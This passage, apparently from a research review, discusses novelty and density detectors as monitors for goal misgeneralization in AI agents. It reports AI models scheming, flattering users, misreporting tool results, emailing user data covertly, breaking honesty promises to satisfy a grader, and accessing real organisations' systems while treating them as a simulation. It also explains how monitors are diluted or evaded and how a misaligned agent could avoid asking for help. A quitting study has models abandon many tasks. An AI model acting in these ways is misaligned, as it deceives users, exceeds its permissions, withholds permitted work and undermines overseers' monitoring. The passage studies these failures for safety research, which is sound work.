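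Averaging over a whole conversation dilutes a short anomaly. Suppose a conversation has 400 tokens, each with a surprisal of 2 nats, giving a perplexity of 7.4. If ten of them have a surprisal of 6 nats instead, the average rises to 2.1 nats and the perplexity to 8.2. If instead 100 of the tokens are flattery with a surprisal of 4 nats each, the perplexity rises to 12.2. Scoring only the most surprising stretch of text would avoid the dilution, but rare names and numbers in harmless conversations can also be surprising, and a false report of success may have no surprising stretch.

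Adding perplexity to the guard score lowered recall on both kinds of tool deception. The extra term can raise the scores of safe conversations, and therefore the alarm threshold, so a conversation with ordinary perplexity needs a higher guard score to trigger an alarm. Tool calls also follow fixed templates, which could make them unusually predictable. This would be a textual version of likelihood inversion, but the study does not report the average perplexities needed to confirm it.

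Activations have a different weakness. Feng and colleagues explain that activations can merge distinctions that were irrelevant in training, much as the CoinRun agent's features probably omitted the coin. The researchers plotted a Qwen guard model's activations along their main directions of variation and found that familiar conversations lay roughly on a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies fell along the same line, although the guard model had never trained on them.

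This explanation fits insecure code less well. Its activations lay away from the line, yet the Mahalanobis distance raised the figure only from 0% to 3.2% in that model. The code may have been unusual without being much further from the average than many safe conversations. The guard model may also have rated the code so safe that the added distance could not offset the rating.

Feng and colleagues tried less specialised activations, taken from Gemma before its safety training. They summarised these in three ways, and none detected any insecure code. Average recall across all six versions of the distance ranged from 39.3% to 44.8%, and the main results use the best version. There was good reason to expect that version to work, since the guard model makes its decision from the last token. But they compared the versions on the held-out failures, so the main results may be somewhat optimistic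 for new failures.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

MOOD also includes 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them. Adding perplexity produced false alarms on 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance produced them on 98.4%. The monitor with the Mahalanobis distance flagged only 1.8% of insecure code, so it flagged a harmless change of language far more often than a harmful change in behaviour.

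Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian reduced the false alarms to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%. So few examples can matter because extreme points have a large effect on a covariance. Suppose the training data has 50,000 conversations, and the 20 new ones all lie 100 standard deviations from the mean in one direction. They add about $20/50{,}000\times100^2=4$ to a variance of 1. The standard deviation in that direction becomes $\sqrt5$, and the distance of a similar conversation falls from 100 to about 45.

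This correction is easy once someone has noticed the problem and checked that the conversations are harmless. However, it would also bring harmful Swahili conversations closer to the average, leaving the guard model to detect them mostly by itself. MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations to test this on. Other languages, topics and formats could each cause a similar burst of alarms, and how much this matters depends on how common they are compared with real failures.

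Feng and colleagues also tried a score that uses no density model. They prompted a language model to rate its certainty that a conversation was aligned, and added this rating to the guard score. The combined score had an average recall of 41.2% and raised false alarms on only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. It caught 47.7% of scheming cases, the same as the guard model with the Mahalanobis distance.

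### Unusual prompts and unusual replies

If a prompt is unusual, a monitor could in principle raise an alarm before the model does anything wrong, but if only the reply is unusual, the misbehaviour has already happened by the time the monitor can detect it. In MOOD, jailbreaks, both kinds of tool deception and insecure code have unusual prompts, whereas scheming, sycophancy and controlling the user involve unusual replies to prompts like those in training.

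The monitor with both density scores caught an average of 67% of cases in the sets with unusual replies, compared with 18% in the sets with unusual prompts. Nearly all of its success with prompts came from jailbreaks. It caught about 1% in the other three prompt sets.

Even the jailbreak result does not show that density scores can give early warning, because the monitors scored whole conversations, including the final reply. A monitor could compute either density score on the prompt alone, but MOOD does not test this. In the failed playlist case, the best time for an alarm would be after the tool returns its error and before the assistant misreports it.

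A late alarm can still prevent harm in a chat if the system withholds the reply until the monitor has checked it. It is less useful when the assistant can take actions, such as sending email. In one conversation from the hidden-tools set, the assistant emails the user's data to someone else and then correctly answers a question about prime numbers. The monitor scores the conversation only once it is complete, after the email has been sent.

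Only some of the test sets clearly involve a wrong goal:

- In the scheming set, the assistant reveals a hidden agenda and plans to avoid detection.
- In the controlling set, it steers the user towards harmful choices.
- Hidden use of tools also suggests an aim that the user does not share.
- Sycophancy and false reports of success could come from a proxy goal of pleasing the user, but a single reply cannot establish this.
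- In a jailbreak, the harmful aim is usually the user's, and the model fails to refuse.
- Insecure code could come from a lack of skill as easily as from a wrong goal.

Every conversation in the scheming set shows the assistant's private reasoning followed by its reply to the user. This format may be unfamiliar to a detector trained on ordinary replies, and MOOD has no harmless conversations in the same format for comparison. Some of the increase from 37.1% to 51.4% may therefore reflect the format rather than the hidden agenda. A model that kept its plans out of its visible reasoning would also leave less evidence for the detector.

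None of these test sets follows one model from training, where the proxy and intended goals agree, to a situation where they diverge. MOOD therefore measures how well a monitor recognises misaligned conversations, which is easier than predicting when a particular model will start to pursue the wrong goal.

### Goal misgeneralization in language models

In early 2026, Plaut reported knowing of no demonstrations of goal misgeneralization outside video games. DeepMind (2022) had already described one small exception, in which Gopher asked users needless questions. But Gopher had not learned this behaviour from a reward, and the questions did no harm.

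Stronger evidence has since come from the text version of CoinRun that Mishra and colleagues built, where the habit of choosing option A spread beyond mathematics. On 50 questions from other subjects, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% after ordinary training. When a prompt offered a choice between something harmful and honest work, the model chose the harmful option in 84% of samples if that option was A and never if it was B. After 200 further training steps with shuffled answers, the model still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects in two of three training runs.

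The study's design suggests that density scores would do badly, although it did not test a novelty detector. A mathematics question whose correct answer is C looks like a training question unless the detector can work out the answer. The reply "A" is also the most familiar reply. Questions from other subjects might well score as novel, but they would do so whether or not the model had learned to prefer A.

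Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built language models that misgeneralize. One model answers correctly on one kind of task but gives the letter after the correct one on another, which it could not do reliably without knowing the right answer. Training another model on tasks marked with the year 2025 improved its performance on those tasks but left it underperforming on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. The researchers present these models as proof that such failures can exist, but do not show how often ordinary training produces them.

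The evidence closest to current commercial systems comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The proxy goal here is to satisfy the grader that scores the model's work. The researchers further trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, these two preferences are swapped.

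Both copies then faced tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. With a late snapshot, the copy that had learned the grader rewards finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. With an earlier snapshot, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the model had become more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences during training.

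Both copies in this experiment received the same kinds of prompt and differed because of their earlier training. A separate density model that scores only the prompts would therefore do no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5) at telling which copy is about to break its promise. Scores based on a copy's own activations might do better, but that would need to be tested, since the experiment did not include any density scores.

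Goal misgeneralization has been observed in language models, most clearly in controlled experiments. None of these studies tested whether a density score gives advance warning of it.

### When models took real systems for a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In two of the incidents, the models' written reasoning mostly described the real internet as a simulation. In the other two, the models treated outside systems as part of the exercise.

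These incidents fit the definition of goal misgeneralization only loosely. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercises and attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. But the models remained highly capable after a shift and pursued their task in a way nobody intended. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suggests this may bias models towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure. If so, an assumption that was correct in training became dangerous when the situation changed.

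The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic later showed each piece of tool output in isolation to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly identified the output as real in about 1% of cases. The output therefore contained evidence of the shift, but the model's reasoning mostly explained it away or ignored it.

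There was also time for a warning. The model reached the real internet at about action 30, settled on a harmful plan between actions 60 and 69, and carried it out around action 1,400. An alarm when it connected would have come at least 30 actions before it settled on the plan.

Anthropic did not apply a density score to these transcripts, so we can only infer whether one would have raised that alarm. A detector trained only on output from simulated environments might have found the real output unfamiliar. But good simulations imitate real systems, and a new simulated exercise could look just as novel. The answer also depends on which training data the detector uses. Plaut notes that a situation can be new compared with a model's later training but familiar from the text it learned from first. Real web pages are common in that text, so a detector based on a language model's perplexity could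 even score the real internet as less novel than a simulation.

The model's own reasoning could weaken the signal further. An Anthropic monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it was not shown the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it was, because the repeated statements about a simulation made the actions seem permissible. A density score does not assess whether actions are permissible, but averaging over long passages of familiar reasoning about simulations could dilute the signal from a few unusual lines of output. Scoring the tool output separately would avoid this dilution.

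An alarm would probably also have to pause the run or alert a person instead of just informing the model. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with added signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility more often but did not clearly change its actions. It stopped following its original route when told directly that it had reached the public internet, but a novelty score is much weaker evidence than that statement.

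For this shift, a direct check for internet access would be simpler than a density model. Anthropic later searched its records for signs such as public web addresses. It has since built monitors to block escapes from test environments, and these reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents.

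## What is an alarm worth once its false alarms are counted?

Most detectors take their alarm threshold from ordinary data, because examples of an agent pursuing a wrong goal are rarely available beforehand.

### What calibration on ordinary data guarantees

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn any score into a decision with a known error rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the version for novelty detection. The operator trains the detector on one part of the ordinary data and scores the $n$ examples in the other part, the calibration set. If higher scores mean more novelty, a new input $x$ gets the p-value

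$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s(x_i)\ge s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

where $\#$ counts the calibration examples that score at least as high as $x$. The detector raises an alarm if $p(x)\le\alpha$.

With 999 calibration examples and $\alpha=0.01$, an alarm requires that at most nine of them score at least as high as the new input. An ordinary input is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. That chance is the same for a flow with a severe likelihood inversion as for a perfect detector, because the ranking argument doesn't depend on how the score works.

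For the same reason, it guarantees nothing about catching wrong goals. A detector that scored inputs at random would flag 1% of ordinary inputs and 1% of dangerous ones. In the earlier illustration of a coin moved away from the wall, a correctly set threshold flagged 1.04% of the shifted levels.

Even the guarantee on the false alarm rate holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Bates and colleagues point out that with 1,600 calibration examples and a target of 1%, the true rate can exceed 1.5%. By the formula they use, this happens with about 3% of calibration sets. They also derive adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. The adjustment raises p-values, which makes alarms harder to trigger. With 1,000 calibration examples, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038.

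*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) guarantees a limit on the probability of a missed case by calibrating on unsafe situations instead. Suppose an operator has recorded 30 of them and sets the alarm to go off at or above their lowest score. A new unsafe situation goes undetected only if it scores below all 30, which has a probability of at most 1/31, or about 3%. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies a related method to a simulated quadcopter, using only 25 unsafe trajectories.

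This guarantee requires the new unsafe cases to come from the same source as the recorded ones. To detect a wrong goal, the operator would need examples of situations where the intended and learned goals diverge, and could often use those examples to retrain the agent. The method also does not limit the false alarm rate. If moving the coin barely changes the score, a threshold low enough to catch most levels with a moved coin will also flag most ordinary levels.

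Luo and colleagues add that missed cases can be correlated, which matters more to a company with a large fleet than to a single driver. Copies of one agent share any wrong goal it has learned, so if the detector misses a situation in one copy, it could miss the same situation in many others at the same time.

### One harmful conversation in 10,000

The best monitor that Feng and colleagues built on Gemma 2 9B had an average recall of 45.7% at a false positive rate of 1%. Suppose a million conversations pass through it and one in 10,000 is harmful. It would flag about 46 of the 100 harmful conversations and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 220 would be real.

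The guard model without density scores would catch about 39 harmful conversations with the same number of false alarms. Catching seven more without adding false alarms is a real gain, but it depends on the harmless traffic resembling the calibration data. If 10,000 of the harmless conversations were in Swahili, the monitor with both density scores would flag about 9,780 of them, and its false alarms would nearly double.

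A stricter threshold may help less than hoped, because it also lowers recall. For example, if halving the false positive rate to 0.5% reduced recall to 35%, the monitor would find 35 harmful conversations and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 144 would be real.

With one real alarm in 220, responding to every alarm is worthwhile if the harm is more than 220 times as great as the burden of one response, assuming a response always prevents the harm. At three minutes per review, a person would spend about 500 hours on these alarms, or 11 hours for each harmful conversation found. That may be time well spent for a conversation that would have leaked a hospital's records, but not for one that contained only flattery.

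An alarm still raises the probability of harm from 0.01% to about 0.46%, so it helps in deciding where to use a more resource-intensive check. Suppose a second monitor catches 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the first monitor's, about 41 real alarms and 100 false ones remain. Two monitors that score the same conversations as unusual would do worse.

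An operator can also control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this as a natural measure of error when many inputs are tested. For a target rate $q$, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $kq/m$, and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values this keeps the false discovery rate at or below $q$, again on average over calibration sets and assuming the ordinary inputs are independent.

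This procedure cannot make a weak score informative. To flag 100 of a million conversations with $q=0.5$, the 100th smallest p-value must be at most 0.00005. The calibration set would need at least 19,999 conversations, since no p-value can be smaller than $1/(n+1)$. About 50 ordinary conversations would have p-values that low by chance, so about 50 harmful ones would also have to score higher than 99.995% of ordinary conversations. If they don't, the procedure will limit false alarms mostly by flagging nothing.

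### Five hundred chances to be wrong

An agent's monitor usually scores every step, so a small error rate adds up. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless task of 500 steps produces at least one with probability

$$1-0.99^{500}\approx 0.993.$$

The detector raises an average of five false alarms per task. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the whole task at 1%, the false-alarm rate per step would have to be about one in 50,000.

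Real steps are not independent. If strange scenery triggers an alarm on one frame, it will probably trigger another on the next, so false alarms cluster and more tasks finish without any than if steps were independent. Dependence also makes a threshold calibrated on single frames less reliable, because 50,000 frames from 100 tasks contain much less information than 50,000 unrelated frames.

Calibrating on whole episodes deals with both problems. The operator records the highest score in each ordinary episode and treats it as a single calibration example. With 99 ordinary episodes, an alarm set to sound only when a score exceeds all 99 of these maxima will sound in at most 1% of new ordinary episodes on average, however strongly the steps within an episode depend on one another. This limit still requires the new episodes to be comparable to the ones used for calibration.

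If scores normally rise at certain moments, such as when a robot grips an object, a single threshold high enough for those moments can be too high for the rest of the episode. In FAIL-Detect, Xu and colleagues therefore use a threshold that follows the average score of successful runs over time, plus a margin that can also vary. They set the margin so that a new successful run stays below the threshold throughout with a chosen probability.

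Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real signals. Suppose ordinary scores follow a normal distribution, and a moved coin raises the score by three standard deviations. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean gives false alarms on 1% of steps and catches the coin on 75% of frames. Raising the threshold to 4.11 standard deviations cuts false alarms to one in 50,000 steps but catches the coin on only 13% of frames. If the coin stays in view for 20 frames and the noise is independent between frames, the higher threshold still has a 94% chance of triggering at least one alarm. But most of the noise comes from scenery, which hardly changes between frames, so the real chance would be lower.

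Frequent alarms can also make a detector look better than it is, because some will happen to come just before a mistake, as some of the random requests for help in CoinRun did.

### When reviewers teach the detector to ignore a danger

Feng and colleagues suggest that developers review unusual but harmless cases and add them to the training data, as they did with 20 Swahili conversations. This makes a detector much more practical because the same harmless novelty doesn't have to trigger an alarm twice.

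Adding false alarms to the detector's training data can make it miss real failures, because the reviewer judges a case by its outcome but the detector learns only what the situation looked like. Suppose the CoinRun detector flags a level with the coin in the middle, and the agent happens to run into the coin on its way to the wall. The reviewer sees a successful run, marks the level as harmless and adds it to the data. After enough such reviews, the detector stops flagging levels with the coin in the middle, even when the agent jumps over the coin.

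Adding the cases only to the calibration set can do the same damage. If levels with a moved coin make up 2% of that set and score higher than everything else, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate on that set falls in the middle of them. About half of new levels with a moved coin then pass without an alarm, even though the detector scores them all above the other levels.

Reviewers could reduce this risk by asking whether a different goal would have led to different behaviour in the same situation, as well as whether the run ended well. Developers could also keep a set of known dangerous cases out of the training data and measure recall on them after every update. Neither precaution helps with a danger nobody has recognised.

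### Pausing, and asking a mentor

The least disruptive response to an alarm is to wait. Delaying a chatbot's reply by a few seconds does little harm, but a self-driving car on a motorway has to keep controlling its speed and steering. Plaut recommends that an agent do nothing or switch to a fallback policy known to be safe until a person can respond. Constant human supervision would remove the need for alarms, but it becomes impractical as the number of agents grows, and people may react too slowly to check every action.

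Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that asking for help can be enough under certain conditions. At each of $T$ steps, an agent sees an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who demonstrates the right action. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, at that step if none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent's regret is the amount by which it falls short of the mentor:

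$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- A mentor is available at every step. The agent can only be about as safe as this mentor, so the result means little unless the mentor is almost always safe.
- The agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class is simple enough to learn in the standard setting without catastrophes. Depending on how simple it is, the inputs may also have to be spread out enough that no small region is too likely.
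- An action that the mentor chose for one input is nearly as safe for similar inputs. Formally, using the answer for $x'$ at $x$ changes the payoff by at most $L\|x-x'\|$ for some constant $L$. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization.

Without the restriction on policies, if the share of steps on which an agent asks its mentor a question falls to zero, its worst-case regret provably approaches 1. This means that in the worst case the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small regions, each with its own correct action. The agent never asks about most regions, so it can only guess there.

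Under these assumptions, the agent uses Hedge, a standard learning algorithm that weights candidate policies and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor. The agent occasionally queries the mentor at random to keep learning. It also queries the mentor whenever the current input is too far from every earlier query that the mentor answered the way the agent now proposes to. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and querying on unfamiliar inputs limits the harm each mistake can do.

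As $T$ grows, the expected total regret approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks. The number of questions can keep growing. If the inputs have $n$ dimensions, the bounds shrink roughly as

$$R_T\sim T^{-1/(2n+1)},\qquad \frac{\text{questions}}{T}\sim T^{-1/(4n+2)},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. For the second expression to fall to 0.1, $T$ has to reach a million steps with one dimension and $10^{42}$ with ten. These are worst-case bounds, and an agent in a gentler environment could become self-sufficient much sooner.

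*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments where actions can have permanent effects and nobody can reset the agent. Here the agent also has to earn reward. Its average regret per step and its rate of asking for help both approach zero.

For a wrong goal, the bound's usefulness depends on how distance is measured. Two CoinRun frames that differ only in the coin's position are close together in pixels, yet the right action can be to jump in one and not in the other. Local generalization then holds only with a very large $L$, which makes the bound nearly useless. It could hold with a moderate $L$ in an encoding where the coin's position counts for more. The agent does not need to know that encoding, but it needs correct distances to its earlier questions, which amounts to having a working novelty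 detector. The theorem shows what a good detector would make possible, but not how to build one. Plaut acknowledges that the theory requires perfect distances and that this is unrealistic.

### Quitting a risky task

If no mentor is available, an agent can abandon the task. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 language models on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts and door locks. The users mean no harm, but their instructions leave out something important. In one task, a user wants to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note that contains two addresses.

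The researchers gave each model three versions of its instructions. The first did not mention quitting, and the second allowed it. The third required the model to quit if it could not rule out harm from any available action or lacked the information to act safely. Another language model then scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

Permission to quit raised safety by an average of 0.17. The detailed instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. These are some of the results with the detailed instructions:

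| Model | Tasks quit | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |

Helpfulness fell only slightly on average, but the change differed between groups of models. It fell by about 0.10 among the six proprietary models and rose by about 0.04 among the six open-weight models, most of which rarely quit. Safety rose by 0.64 among the proprietary models and by 0.15 among the open-weight ones.

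Claude 4 Sonnet could quit nearly three quarters of its tasks and stay almost as helpful because, Bonagiri and colleagues explain, the models mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. But the benchmark's designers built every task around a possible danger, which the simulator tries to bring about, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a model would needlessly quit an ordinary task. If only one task in 10,000 were dangerous, needless quitting could easily do more harm than justified quitting prevents.

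The safety score also favours inaction, since an agent that quits before using any tool takes no risk. The detailed instructions told the models to think about danger as well as to quit, so Plaut, who supervised the study, plans a comparison with instructions that mention safety but not quitting. The models judged the risk themselves, without a density score.

### Would a misaligned agent ask for help?

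Both asking and quitting leave the decision to the agent, and a misaligned agent that expects a person to stop it has a reason to keep quiet. Plaut replies that the method belongs in training, which can continue after deployment. The idea is to design an agent that is uncertain about its own objective and so gains from asking, because it learns more about what it should be doing.

This is a reasonable answer to the worry about deception, provided that the uncertainty survives training. Ordinary goal misgeneralization is a different problem. The CoinRun agent is not deceiving anyone, but if its network does not represent the coin, being more willing to cooperate would not help it ask at the right moment.

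An external detector that scores raw observations avoids both problems in principle. Its alarm has to pause the agent, because an agent that can ignore the warning still decides whether to continue.

Even such a detector is not fully independent of the agent, because the agent's actions affect what the camera records. A score based on the agent's written reasoning is even less independent, because the agent controls that text. A novelty detector also has no information about the intended goal, so a person or some other check must still identify each false alarm as false.
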